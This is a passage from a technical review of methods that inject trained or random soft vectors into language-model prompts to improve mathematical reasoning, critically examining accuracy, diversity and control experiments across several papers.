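On AIME24, LTPO's search took only 1.9 seconds per problem, about as long as the model needs to write 86 tokens. All the time LTPO saved came from its shorter answers, which averaged 1,420 tokens, compared with 2,886 for chain of thought. Ye and colleagues conclude that LTPO compresses the thinking into its vectors.

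The instruction to keep calculations brief, which only LTPO's prompt included, is a simpler explanation for its speed. Timing the untuned placeholders would have separated the two explanations, but this was not done. SoftCoT, whose instruction is very similar, was even faster on AIME24 but solved none of the problems, so a short answer doesn't show that the reasoning happened in the vectors. In the re-run on MATH-500, LTPO's solutions were slightly longer than ordinary ones, at 592 tokens against 576.

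LatentSeek took more than 25 times as long as LTPO on average. In the time LatentSeek takes on GSM8K, a model could write eight to ten ordinary solutions and take a majority vote. In Xu and colleagues' tests, voting over ten solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7.5 points without any vectors. That is slightly more than LatentSeek's best gain of 6.8 points on GSM8K, though the benchmarks differ. Neither side-by-side comparison gives the baseline this extra time, so they can't show that LatentSeek improves accuracy more than voting would in the same time.

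## Do blank or random vectors help as well?

If injection itself improves reasoning, vectors with no learned content should help too. Researchers had added empty tokens to a model's input before anyone optimised vectors for reasoning, and those experiments help show when extra positions are useful on their own.

### Pause tokens and filler tokens

A model that has read 50 tokens has only 50 hidden states in each layer to draw on when it predicts the next one. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) loosened this limit by putting several copies of a pause token after the question and ignoring the model's output until the last copy. All the copies share one trained embedding of 1,024 numbers, in a model with a billion parameters, so the token can hold very little information about any task.

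Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 130 million and one billion parameters on text with pause tokens inserted at random, then fine-tuned them with 10 or 50 pauses after each question. The larger model beat an ordinarily trained one on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, but GSM8K accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%, a gain of about 13 problems out of 1,319. When pauses were added only in fine-tuning, fewer tasks improved and GSM8K accuracy fell. A row of full stops did not help an ordinarily trained model.

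Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where meaningless tokens would clearly help. In their task, 3SUM, the model decides whether any three entries in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately and the tens are dropped. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which leaves 0 once the ten is dropped.

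A transformer with 34 million parameters was perfectly accurate at judging whether any three entries in a list of 12 cancel out when a long row of dots separated the list from the answer. Without the dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as much training. The hidden state at each dot can hold the sum of one pair of entries, and the next layer can check whether a third entry cancels that sum. The model can do this at all the dots in parallel.

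The model learned to use the dots only because half its training examples showed the pair sums written out in a fixed order. When trained with dots alone, it did no better than without them. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on the one before also failed in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues explain that such step-by-step work can't run in parallel, so a model can't transfer it to the dots. Most written mathematics is step-by-step, which may be why commercial models from 2023 gained nothing from filler.

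Some newer models benefit from filler without being trained on it. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when it had to answer immediately, improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems if a stretch of counting was placed before the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains with DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler before the question did not help.

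Brauer and colleagues also copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one addition problem into another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore held results specific to the problem, although the dots themselves meant nothing.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write a short sequence of reserved tokens instead of verbal reasoning. The tokens start with random embeddings and become useful only after training has given them content. The trained models performed about as well as with written reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

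In the pause and filler experiments, the model had little or no room to reason in words. A model that writes a 500-token solution already has 500 extra positions to work with, so adding 8 or 20 more should matter much less. If blank vectors help a model that also writes out its reasoning, extra working space is probably not the main reason.

### LTPO's untuned placeholders

Ye and colleagues tested blank vectors in that setting. They appended several untuned copies of the embedding of the unknown-word token, [UNK], to the prompt and let the model write its solution as usual. The table compares this control with chain of thought and LTPO. The last three columns exclude the two small AIME test sets.

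| Model | Chain of thought, all five benchmarks | Placeholders | LTPO | Chain of thought, without AIME | Placeholders | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.35 | 45.94 | 48.66 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.54 | 42.56 | 46.38 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.53 | 54.37 | 56.79 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 54.59 | 52.71 | 55.86 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.4 |

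On Llama-3.1-8B, the placeholders account for 3.6 points of LTPO's 6.3-point gain, or 57%. On Qwen-3-14B, they lower the overall average by 1.9 points, but the drop comes entirely from AIME, where the model solved two problems with placeholders and six without. On the three larger benchmarks, placeholders account for about three-quarters of LTPO's gain on both Llama models and 62% on Qwen-3-14B. The exception is Qwen-2.5-7B, where placeholders hurt performance and LTPO barely helps.

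Ye and colleagues conclude that the gains are "fundamentally driven by" optimisation, not merely by adding placeholders. They cite LTPO's lead over unoptimised placeholders, which is 3.8 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 3.2 points on Qwen-3-14B. More than four-fifths of each lead comes from AIME. On the larger benchmarks, optimisation adds between 0.8 and 1.8 points over the placeholders. Their conclusion may hold for competition problems, but most of the gain on easier ones comes from adding the placeholders.

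Even the part of the gain attributed to placeholders may come from LTPO's longer instruction, since no baseline uses that instruction without vectors. With placeholders, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 69.6% to 76.7% on GSM8K, a difference that a change of wording could easily account for.

### How to make a random soft prompt

A placeholder is still a token from the model's vocabulary. *From Noise to Diversity* uses vectors that match no token and makes them as follows:

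1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in the model's embedding table.
2. Draw every number in every new vector independently from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. Insert 10, 15 or 20 of these vectors into the embedded prompt.
4. Draw new vectors for each attempt at a problem.

The random vectors are therefore about as long as real embeddings but point in arbitrary directions. As a prefix, they go before the whole prompt, including any chat markers. As a suffix, the default, they go between the problem and the marker that ends the user's turn. The infix version adds a sentence like LTPO's, saying that the special tokens contain compressed reasoning, which is false for random vectors.

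The paper gives a mathematical reason for drawing random vectors with equal variance in every direction. Nobody knows beforehand which direction would make the model prefer a different word, so the vectors should vary in all of them. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and a total variance of 2. An equal split gives every direction a variance of 1, while a split of 1.9 and 0.1 leaves one direction with only 0.1. In d dimensions, the direction with the least variance can have at most 1/d of the total, and only an equal split achieves this.

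The distribution of the random vectors hardly matters. The paper also tested vectors with the uneven spread of real embeddings and vectors of exactly equal length. On each of two models, MATH-500 accuracy with the three kinds differed by no more than about one point. Scaling the random vectors by factors from 0.25 to 4 kept the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct between 73.5% and 74.3%, compared with 73.0% without vectors.

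Accuracy changed little as the number of vectors rose to 32, then fell to 72.9% with 64 and 71.1% with 128. This fits the earlier formula, in which injecting more vectors takes more attention away from the text.

For its main accuracy results, the paper tried 10, 15 and 20 random vectors on each model and benchmark and used the selected number. It kept the number fixed for TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT, which gives random vectors a slight advantage. The paper acknowledges this selection effect, and its diversity tests always use 20 vectors.

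### Accuracy with random vectors

The table shows percentage accuracy with greedy decoding for one draw of the random vectors. "Chat" means a base model received a chat template it had not learned.

| Model | MATH-500, none | Prefix | Suffix | GSM8K, none | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.2 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 85.8 | 76.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
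| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain text | 72.2 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain text | 61.4 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, chat | 34.4 | 63.4 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 67.0 | 50.6 |

Random vectors changed the scores of the two instruction-tuned Qwen models by less than two points in either direction, which is within sampling error. On AIME24, the suffix raised both models' averages over five draws by 3.3 points, or one problem. The paper emphasises that random vectors reach about the same accuracy as trained ones, but here that is mainly because neither kind does much for a model that already works properly.

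With a random prefix, Llama's GSM8K score averaged 76.3% over five draws, more than nine points below the baseline. The prefix goes before the marker that normally opens every Llama text, so the drop may come from the unfamiliar beginning rather than the noise itself.

The base models lost even more when a suffix followed a plain-text prompt. GSM8K accuracy fell by 30 points on the 7B model and 19 on the 1.5B model. The same suffix is harmless in a chat prompt, possibly because a few familiar markers separate the random vectors from the solution, whereas in plain text the model has to start writing straight after them.

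With the unsuitable chat template, random vectors recovered much of the lost accuracy. Over five draws, a random prefix raised the 1.5B model from 34.4% to 61.6% on MATH-500 and from 37.5% to 66.1% on GSM8K. A random suffix raised the 7B model from 52.2% to 69.4% on MATH-500 and from 58.3% to 75.9% on GSM8K. This shows that injecting vectors can change accuracy a great deal even when they are untrained.

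This does not show better reasoning, though, because removing the template works about as well as adding the vectors on MATH-500 and better on GSM8K. The vectors therefore undo only part of the template's harm. They can also add to it, as they lowered the 7B model's AIME24 score from 23.3% to an average of 9.3%.

TTSV also uses a prefix, so the random-prefix results are the closest comparison. A random prefix raised the 7B model only to 57.4% on MATH-500, whereas Kang and colleagues reached 74.4%, TTSV's best-known result, from a similar baseline. The comparison isn't exact, because TTSV's vectors start with a standard deviation of 1, while the random vectors for the instruction-tuned 7B model have one of about 0.02.

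The paper's tests outside mathematics used two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are to write short programs, and the other benchmarks consist of short-answer questions about ethics, general knowledge and everyday physics. Scores with random vectors are averages over five draws.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, none | Prefix | Suffix | 7B, none | Prefix | Suffix |
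|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| MBPP+ | 48.1 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | 60.8 | 63.7 | 59.6 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| ETHICS, justice | 60.4 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| MMLU | 61.3 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 87.6 |

All eight code scores rose, by 2.1 to 6.2 points, while the short-answer scores changed little overall. The paper suggests that random vectors help when a model writes at length, because an early change can then lead to a different result. But MATH-500 solutions are also long, and accuracy on them hardly changed. The vectors may instead have changed how the models laid out their code, much as they helped base models that were given the wrong template. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

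### Changing the first words

Single-attempt accuracy can stay the same while the attempts become more varied. *From Noise to Diversity* argues that this is the main effect of random vectors. They disturb the first few words of a solution and then lose influence as the text grows. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a random suffix raised the average entropy from 0.133 to 0.194 over the first 5% of the solution, but only from 0.087 to 0.105 over the whole solution. A random prefix hardly changed either figure.

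A higher temperature also raises entropy, but it leaves the ranking of candidate tokens unchanged, while an injected vector can move a less probable token to the top. The table compares the model's first-token predictions with its ordinary predictions at a temperature of 1, the setting at which it solves 73.9% of MATH-500 problems.

| | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Random suffix, temperature 1 |
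|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with ordinary predictions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Probability outside the ordinary top ten | 5.2% | 29.1% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 20.8% | 1.4% | 73.3% |

The random suffix changes the first prediction about as much as a very high temperature would, but without ruining accuracy. The accuracy comparison puts temperature at a disadvantage, though, because a high temperature disturbs every word of the solution, while the vectors act mostly at the start.

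The paper addresses this with schedules that lower the temperature as the model writes. Even with the mildest, which falls steadily from 2 to 1 over 547 tokens, the model solved only 73.6% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.8% at a constant temperature of 1. But that schedule keeps the temperature above 1.8 for more than 100 tokens, whereas the first 5% of an average solution is about 29 tokens. None of the schedules raises the temperature for only the first few words, which would be a closer match.

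Ranking also matters less than the paper implies. Ordinary sampling can already draw the second-ranked token, so swapping the top two doesn't make a new continuation possible. The vectors could do so by promoting tokens that sampling would otherwise exclude. In the repeated-attempt tests, the model sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and a large disturbance can bring new tokens into that group.

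The paper tested whether the early changes lead to different solutions by generating 300 solutions to each of 64 problems with and without random vectors. A separate model turned each solution into a vector representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar ones. With random vectors, the average distance between solutions was 1.4 times as large, and it rose on 56 of the 64 problems. The distance between groups was 5.4 times as large, while solutions within a group stayed equally close. Differences in wording or layout could contribute to these distances, so the distances don't directly measure how many distinct methods the solutions used.

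### From six AIME problems to eleven

More varied solutions should raise Pass@N, and they did on AIME24. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with 16 attempts at each problem. The temperature is 1 except in the second row.

| Setting | MATH-500, Pass@16 | AIME24, Pass@4 | AIME24, Pass@8 | AIME24, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 91.8 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| No vectors, temperature 1.2 | 91.6 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
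| TTSV | 91.4 | 15.4 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| LTPO | 91.6 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| SoftCoT | 91.4 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 30.0 |
| Random suffix, new for each attempt | 92.8 | 21.4 | 27.7 | 36.7 |

On MATH-500, the one-point gain is too small to mean much. On AIME24, Pass@16 rose from 20.0% to 36.7%, from 6 problems to 11. The model solved the same six in both settings and another five only with random vectors. If random vectors made no difference, all five would favour them by chance one time in 32. Luck could therefore explain the gain, though it is not the most likely explanation.

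The shape of the curves also suggests a real difference. Going from 8 to 16 attempts added nine points with random vectors but less than one without vectors, so more attempts without vectors would probably have found few new answers. But the steep rise with random vectors means the model solved several of the 11 problems in only one or two of its 16 attempts. Another run might therefore give a noticeably different total, and correct answers this rare would lose a majority vote.

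With one random draw reused for all 16 attempts, the model solved nine problems (30.0%). A fixed draw can't make one attempt differ from another, so fresh draws account for at most two of the five extra problems. The other three could come from a general shift in how the model starts its solutions, or from chance. Repeating the experiment with several fixed draws and with other models would show how much the fresh draws contribute.

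### One problem, worked through

The paper illustrates the change with an AIME problem about a list of positive integers. The list adds up to 30, its only mode (most common value) is 9, and its median is an integer that isn't in the list. The task is to find the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list.

The last condition means the list must have an even number of entries, because the median of an odd-length list is its middle entry and is therefore in the list. With four entries, two of them 9, the other two add up to 12. Choosing 5 and 7 gives the list 5, 7, 9, 9, whose median is (7 + 9)/2 = 8. The sum of the squares is 25 + 49 + 81 + 81 = 236.

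Without vectors, all 16 attempts failed. In the paper's example, the model started by assuming an odd length and built the list 2, 3, 7, 9, 9. It then wrongly wrote that the median, 7, wasn't in the list, and answered 224. With random vectors, three attempts gave the correct answer, 236. One of them first considered a list of four entries and calculated the median correctly.

The paper attributes the improvement to a different choice in the opening sentences. Attempts that considered an even length rose from three to six, which fits this explanation, but attempts that committed to an odd length also rose, from six to eight. Changes this small among 16 attempts could easily be chance. Two of the three correct answers followed partly faulty reasoning. The example shows how a different opening can lead to a solution, but it is weak evidence that random vectors produce better openings.

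### Using random vectors to collect training data

Rare correct answers are more useful when a known answer can be used to pick them out. *From Noise to Diversity* uses random vectors in this way to collect solutions for fine-tuning. It starts with 45,792 mathematics problems and keeps the 32,737 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved at most once in four ordinary attempts. The model then makes eight new attempts at each of these problems, either without vectors or with a random suffix. When suffixes are used, each of the eight attempts has a different one, and the same eight are reused for every problem in a run.

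For each method, the paper fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on that method's correct solutions, then tests the copy without vectors on five other sets of problems. The table gives averages over three runs, and the numbers of solutions can be calculated from the accuracies.

| | No vectors | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts on hard problems | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| Hard problems solved at least once | 23.8% | 49.7% |
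| Correct solutions for training | about 14,500 | about 45,700 |
| Average test accuracy after training | 42.1% | 43.8% |

Accuracy on the hard problems triples, which is surprising because the same kind of suffix left this model's scores on MATH-500 and GSM8K almost unchanged. Part of the explanation must be how the paper chose the problems. The hard subset contains problems that the model failed without random vectors, so it favours any method that fails on different ones. Suppose two methods each solve 50 out of 100 problems, and 40 of these are the same. The second method solves 10 of the 50 problems that the first fails, so it looks much better on those 50, although both methods are equally accurate overall.

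This probably can't explain the whole difference. If the two methods were equally accurate on the full collection, random vectors would have to lower accuracy by about 30 points on the remaining 13,055 problems. They caused no such loss on the standard benchmarks.

Something in the set-up, such as the prompt format, may also have made the ordinary attempts less accurate, and the vectors may have partly corrected it. For 71% of the problems in the collection, the model succeeded at most once in four tries. That share seems high for a model that scores 83% on MATH-500, although the collection may be harder. Running both methods on all the problems, or choosing the hard ones with a different model, would help settle the question.

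Fine-tuning raised average test accuracy from 40.3% to 42.1% with ordinary solutions and to 43.8% with solutions found using random vectors. The second training set was about three times as large, and each run went through its data once, so the model also had about three times as many updates. The paper notes that its comparison mixes the amount of data with its composition. Training on an equal number of solutions from each method would separate the two. Even if the extra data explains the whole gain, random vectors would still be a way to collect more data with little compute, provided they continue to yield about three times as many solutions.

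The conference abstract of *From Noise to Diversity* highlights gains from adding random vectors during reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The current version moves this experiment to an appendix and replaces it with one on fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a best average of 54.4% over five benchmarks when trained with random vectors and 53.2% without them. Each figure comes from a single run, at the checkpoint that scored highest on those same benchmarks, so the 1.2-point difference is weak evidence that the vectors helped.

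## Does performance depend on what the vectors have learned?

On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models, random vectors reached about the same accuracy as trained ones. The trained vectors could still hold something useful, because two soft prompts can reach the same score in different ways. *From Noise to Diversity* therefore also tests the trained vectors directly by replacing or scrambling them and measuring accuracy again. The tests cover TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with a partial replication on the 7B version.

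### Replacing and scrambling the vectors

TTSV places 20 vectors before the prompt, LTPO places eight inside it, and SoftCoT places four inside it. The tests changed these vectors in four ways but kept their number and position the same.

- Replacement swaps the first half of the vectors, a randomly chosen half, or all of them for random ones.
- Shuffling keeps the vectors but changes their order.
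- Permutation rearranges the numbers within each vector. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) might become (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), which has the same length but points in another direction.
- Overtraining repeats the training of TTSV and SoftCoT at 1,000 times the learning rate, to check that the model reacts to the vectors at all.

The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Method | No vectors | Trained | All replaced | Permuted |
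|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | TTSV | 73.0 | 72.3 | 75.1 | 71.9 |
| 1.5B | LTPO | 73.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| 1.5B | SoftCoT | 73.0 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 7B | TTSV | 83.2 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 7B | LTPO | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| 7B | SoftCoT | 83.2 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

Destroying what the vectors had learned made no consistent difference to scores. On the smaller model, TTSV scored almost three points higher after random vectors replaced its whole prefix. On GSM8K with the 7B model, full replacement changed the three methods' scores by at most 0.08 points, or about one problem out of 1,319.

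If each trained vector carried part of the useful content, accuracy should fall steadily as random vectors replace more of them. Only SoftCoT on the 7B model shows this pattern. It scored 83.7% with all its vectors trained, 83.3% and 83.1% with half of them replaced in two different ways, and 82.5% with all of them replaced. On the same model, LTPO scored 82.9% whether its vectors were all trained or all random, but 81.7% and 81.9% with half of each.

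On the 7B model, the trained vectors still score slightly higher than random ones, by 1.5 points for TTSV and 1.1 for SoftCoT. Chance could easily produce these differences, which amount to seven and six problems out of 500. The trained vectors' improvement over using no vectors accounts for less than half of each difference, and the rest comes from random vectors doing slightly worse than no vectors. SoftCoT kept its full score after permutation, so the order of the numbers in its vectors can't explain its advantage over random ones. The size of the vectors might, because permuting the numbers preserves it and replacing them with random ones doesn't.

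Shuffling the vectors had no consistent effect either, but this is a weak test of whether their learned content matters. Attention ignores order except through positional information, so useful vectors could still work in a different order.

### A gain has to exist before a test can remove it

*From Noise to Diversity* concludes from these tests that "the observed gains arise primarily from embedding injection itself". But on MATH-500 and GSM8K the learned vectors had produced hardly any gains, so there was little to lose by replacing them with untrained ones. Similar scores after the replacement are therefore no evidence that injection itself helps on these benchmarks.

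The largest gain in these tests is SoftCoT's on AIME24 with the 7B model, from 13.3% without vectors to 17.8%. The score was 16.7% with random replacement, which preserves three-quarters of the gain, and 14.4% with shuffling. The full gain is only about one and a third problems out of 30, which is too small for the random-replacement result to support the injection explanation.

The tests also do not rule out modest effects. On the smaller model, TTSV's MATH-500 score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. With three seeds for each condition, seed variation alone gives the difference between two averages a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a real benefit of two points could go unnoticed. The results do rule out a large benefit from learned content on these two models, and they show that the models did not depend on the trained vectors.

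A replacement test would be far more informative on the base models, where TTSV gained a lot and a format mismatch probably lowered the starting scores. The closest substitute is a comparison of results from two laboratories. On MATH-500, a random prefix gained nearly as much as the optimised one on the 1.5B model (27 points against 29), but far less on the 7B model.

Kang and colleagues also have evidence that training contributed to the gain on the 1.5B model. TTSV starts from a random prefix, and accuracy kept rising over the passes through MATH-500 as the entropy fell. If the random prefix had supplied the whole gain, accuracy would have stayed flat. So optimisation probably helps in that setting, even if it only compensates better for a bad prompt.

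### How far did training move the vectors?

A content test also needs some learned content to destroy. TTSV's vectors start as random numbers, so it matters how far the optimiser takes them. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which means that one update changes a number by roughly the learning rate at most. The limit on the total shift is therefore about:

number of updates × average learning rate

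On MATH-500, Kang and colleagues made about 640 updates at an average learning rate of about 0.0005. Each number in the prefix could therefore move by at most about 0.32, and only if every update pushed it in the same direction. If the directions were random, the typical shift would be about 0.015. The starting numbers have a standard deviation of 1, so even if every number moved by 0.32, a trained vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its random start.

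The table applies the same estimate to other runs. It assumes that the re-run in *From Noise to Diversity* optimised a separate prefix for each benchmark, as Kang and colleagues did, and that its learning rate fell almost to zero.

| TTSV run | Updates | Average rate | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, MATH-500 | 640 | 0.0005 | 0.32 |
| Original, AIME24 | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Re-run, 1.5B, MATH-500 | 640 | 0.0005 | 0.32 |
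| Re-run, 7B, MATH-500 | 640 | 0.000005 | 0.003 |
| Overtrained, 1.5B, MATH-500 | 640 | 0.5 | 320 |

How much a shift of 0.003 matters depends on the prefix's starting values, and *From Noise to Diversity* gives the learning rate but not the distribution of those values. If the re-run used the same distribution as the original, training changed the 7B model's random prefix by at most 0.3%. If the prefix instead started at the scale of the model's embeddings, which have a standard deviation of about 0.023, training could have changed it by up to 14%. The starting values matter even more on the 1.5B model, where training could have moved the prefix by up to a third of its starting spread in the first case and rewritten it completely in the second.

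With the original starting values, the content tests on the 7B prefix compare random vectors with other random vectors. Permuting the numbers in a randomly drawn vector gives another vector that was equally likely to be drawn, so there is no reason to expect either permutation or replacement to lower accuracy.

The estimate also casts doubt on one of the original results, in which a prefix raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from four solved problems to seven on AIME24. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so 20 passes in batches of 16 give 40 updates, which can have moved the prefix by no more than about 2% of its starting spread. Either this small shift was enough, or most of the gain came from the random start or from luck.

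TTSV training aims only to lower entropy, so entropy is a more direct check on whether it worked. In the re-run, the average entropy of the 1.5B model's solutions to MATH-500 fell by less than 1%, from 0.0871 without vectors to 0.0864 with TTSV. Over the first 5% of each solution, it rose slightly. The instruction-tuned model already gave its top choice an average probability of 97%, so there was little uncertainty left to remove. Kang and colleagues, however, found that their prefix removed most of the high-entropy tokens on AMC23 with the base 7B model. The content tests therefore used prefixes that barely lowered entropy, unlike the prefixes behind the published gains.

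### The same estimate for LTPO and SoftCoT

For LTPO on MATH-500, the re-run used a learning rate of 0.005 and a noise level that started at 20 and fell by 5% per step. With a typical reward of 5, the first step moves each number in the vectors by about 0.005 × 5/20, or 0.00125. Later steps are larger because they are divided by a smaller noise level. For steps in unrelated directions, the squared sizes add, so after 20 steps the typical shift is about 0.01, a little under half the spread of the 7B model's embeddings. With the AIME24 settings, the shift is about 0.4, or 17 times that spread.

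This assumes that LTPO keeps the updated vectors. Ye and colleagues leave unclear whether it does this or keeps the noisy candidate with the highest reward. If it keeps the noisy candidate, the typical shift on MATH-500 is between 7.5 and 20, which is hundreds of times the spread of the embeddings, so almost nothing of the placeholders would remain.

LTPO's updates are so noisy that its optimised vectors point in mostly random directions. As expected, replacing them with fresh random vectors hardly changed accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about what vectors a better optimiser could find.

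SoftCoT, by contrast, trained its projection on GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems ten times in batches of four, which makes nearly 19,000 updates. At the 1.5B model's learning rate of 0.00002, an optimiser like AdamW could move each weight by up to 0.37 over those updates. A common default starts every weight in a matrix of this size between −0.026 and 0.026, so training could easily have overwritten the random starting values.

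The trained soft thoughts also changed the model's output much more than random vectors did. Over the first 5% of a solution, entropy was 0.42 with SoftCoT, three times the 0.14 with random vectors inserted at a similar point. With no vectors, it was 0.13. *From Noise to Diversity* nevertheless describes the trained and random vectors as having similar effects on the output. SoftCoT's vectors evidently contain something that affects how the model begins a solution, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

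SoftCoT's content test is therefore the fairest of the three, although it showed no gain either. This may be partly because the projection learned to produce 32 soft thoughts per problem, while the tests used only four.

### What the overtrained vectors show

At 1,000 times the normal learning rate, TTSV's accuracy on the 1.5B model fell to 4.2% on MATH-500 and 2.6% on GSM8K. SoftCoT's fell to 30.6% and 36.0%, with standard deviations of more than 20 points, so accuracy dropped far more with some seeds than with others.

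As intended, this test rules out the possibility that the model ignores the vectors. It also shows that injection is not always harmless or helpful regardless of what the vectors contain, since these vectors occupied the same positions as before and ruined the answers.

But these vectors are extreme, because setting TTSV's learning rate to 1 lets each number move by up to about 320 from a start near zero. Qwen models rescale the vector at each position before attention, so magnitude alone may not explain the drop in performance. Testing random vectors of the same magnitude, or the overtrained vectors with their numbers shuffled, would show whether magnitude or direction is responsible. Extreme vectors could harm performance even if the differences between ordinary vectors don't affect it.

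AIME24 is an exception. The overtrained TTSV prefix scored 8.9% there, higher than the normal prefix's 6.7%. If each benchmark had its own prefix, the one for AIME24 received only a sixteenth as many updates as the one for MATH-500, so it had much less opportunity to degrade.

### Soft prompts that copy an expert

The best evidence that what the vectors learn can affect performance comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They use pairs of published models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, which they call the expert. They freeze the earlier model and place 256 vectors in its system message, the part of a chat prompt that holds general instructions. The vectors are trained to make the frozen model more likely to write the expert's correct solutions.

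The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of each solution, where p is the probability the frozen model gives to the expert's next token. Unlike TTSV and LTPO, the method learns from expert solutions.

The table gives percentage scores for five of the 23 combinations of model and task.

| Task | Frozen model | Alone | With soft prompt | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B | 76.5 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
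| Mathematics | Qwen3-Swallow-8B | 63.7 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics | OLMo-3-7B | 43.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Programming | Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 55.7 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Repairing software | Qwen3-32B | 24.9 | 45.7 | 44.1 |

In 22 of the 23 cases, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the expert's improvement. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks. In one GPT-OSS run, recovery peaked at 92.6% but fell to 85.7% by the end. The gains don't depend on this selection, though. In another experiment, which always used the last checkpoint, a mathematics prompt raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on AIME24 from 55.9% to 80.9%, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem.

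That experiment also comes close to testing whether the vectors' content matters. Zhang and colleagues trained separate prompts for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, then joined them into one prompt of 1,024 vectors. Removing the instruction-following prompt lowered the score on IFBench, a test of that skill, by 12.9 points. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond by 6.5 points and raised the programming score by 1.9. Each removal takes away 256 vectors, so if the gain came only from injecting vectors, it shouldn't matter which 256 were removed.

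Some of the benefit is less specific to the training task. The instruction-following prompt alone raised the scores on AIME24 and GPQA Diamond by about 14 points in total, although its training was unrelated to either. It may have passed on a general behaviour of the expert, such as more careful reasoning. Alternatively, any 256 vectors in the same position might help this model a little. Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy with random or scrambled vectors, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

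### A habit that instructions did not pass on

Zhang and colleagues did measure what an untrained prompt does to the frozen model's predictions. They had the frozen GPT-OSS model and the expert read the same solutions, and at every token they compared the two models' next-token probabilities. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

gap = Σ p(expert) × log(p(expert) / p(model))

Suppose the expert would continue with "Check" with probability 0.6 and "Thus" with probability 0.4, while the frozen model's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The gap is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5, or 0.38. If a soft prompt changes the frozen model's probabilities to 0.5 each, the gap falls to 0.02, a reduction of about 95%.

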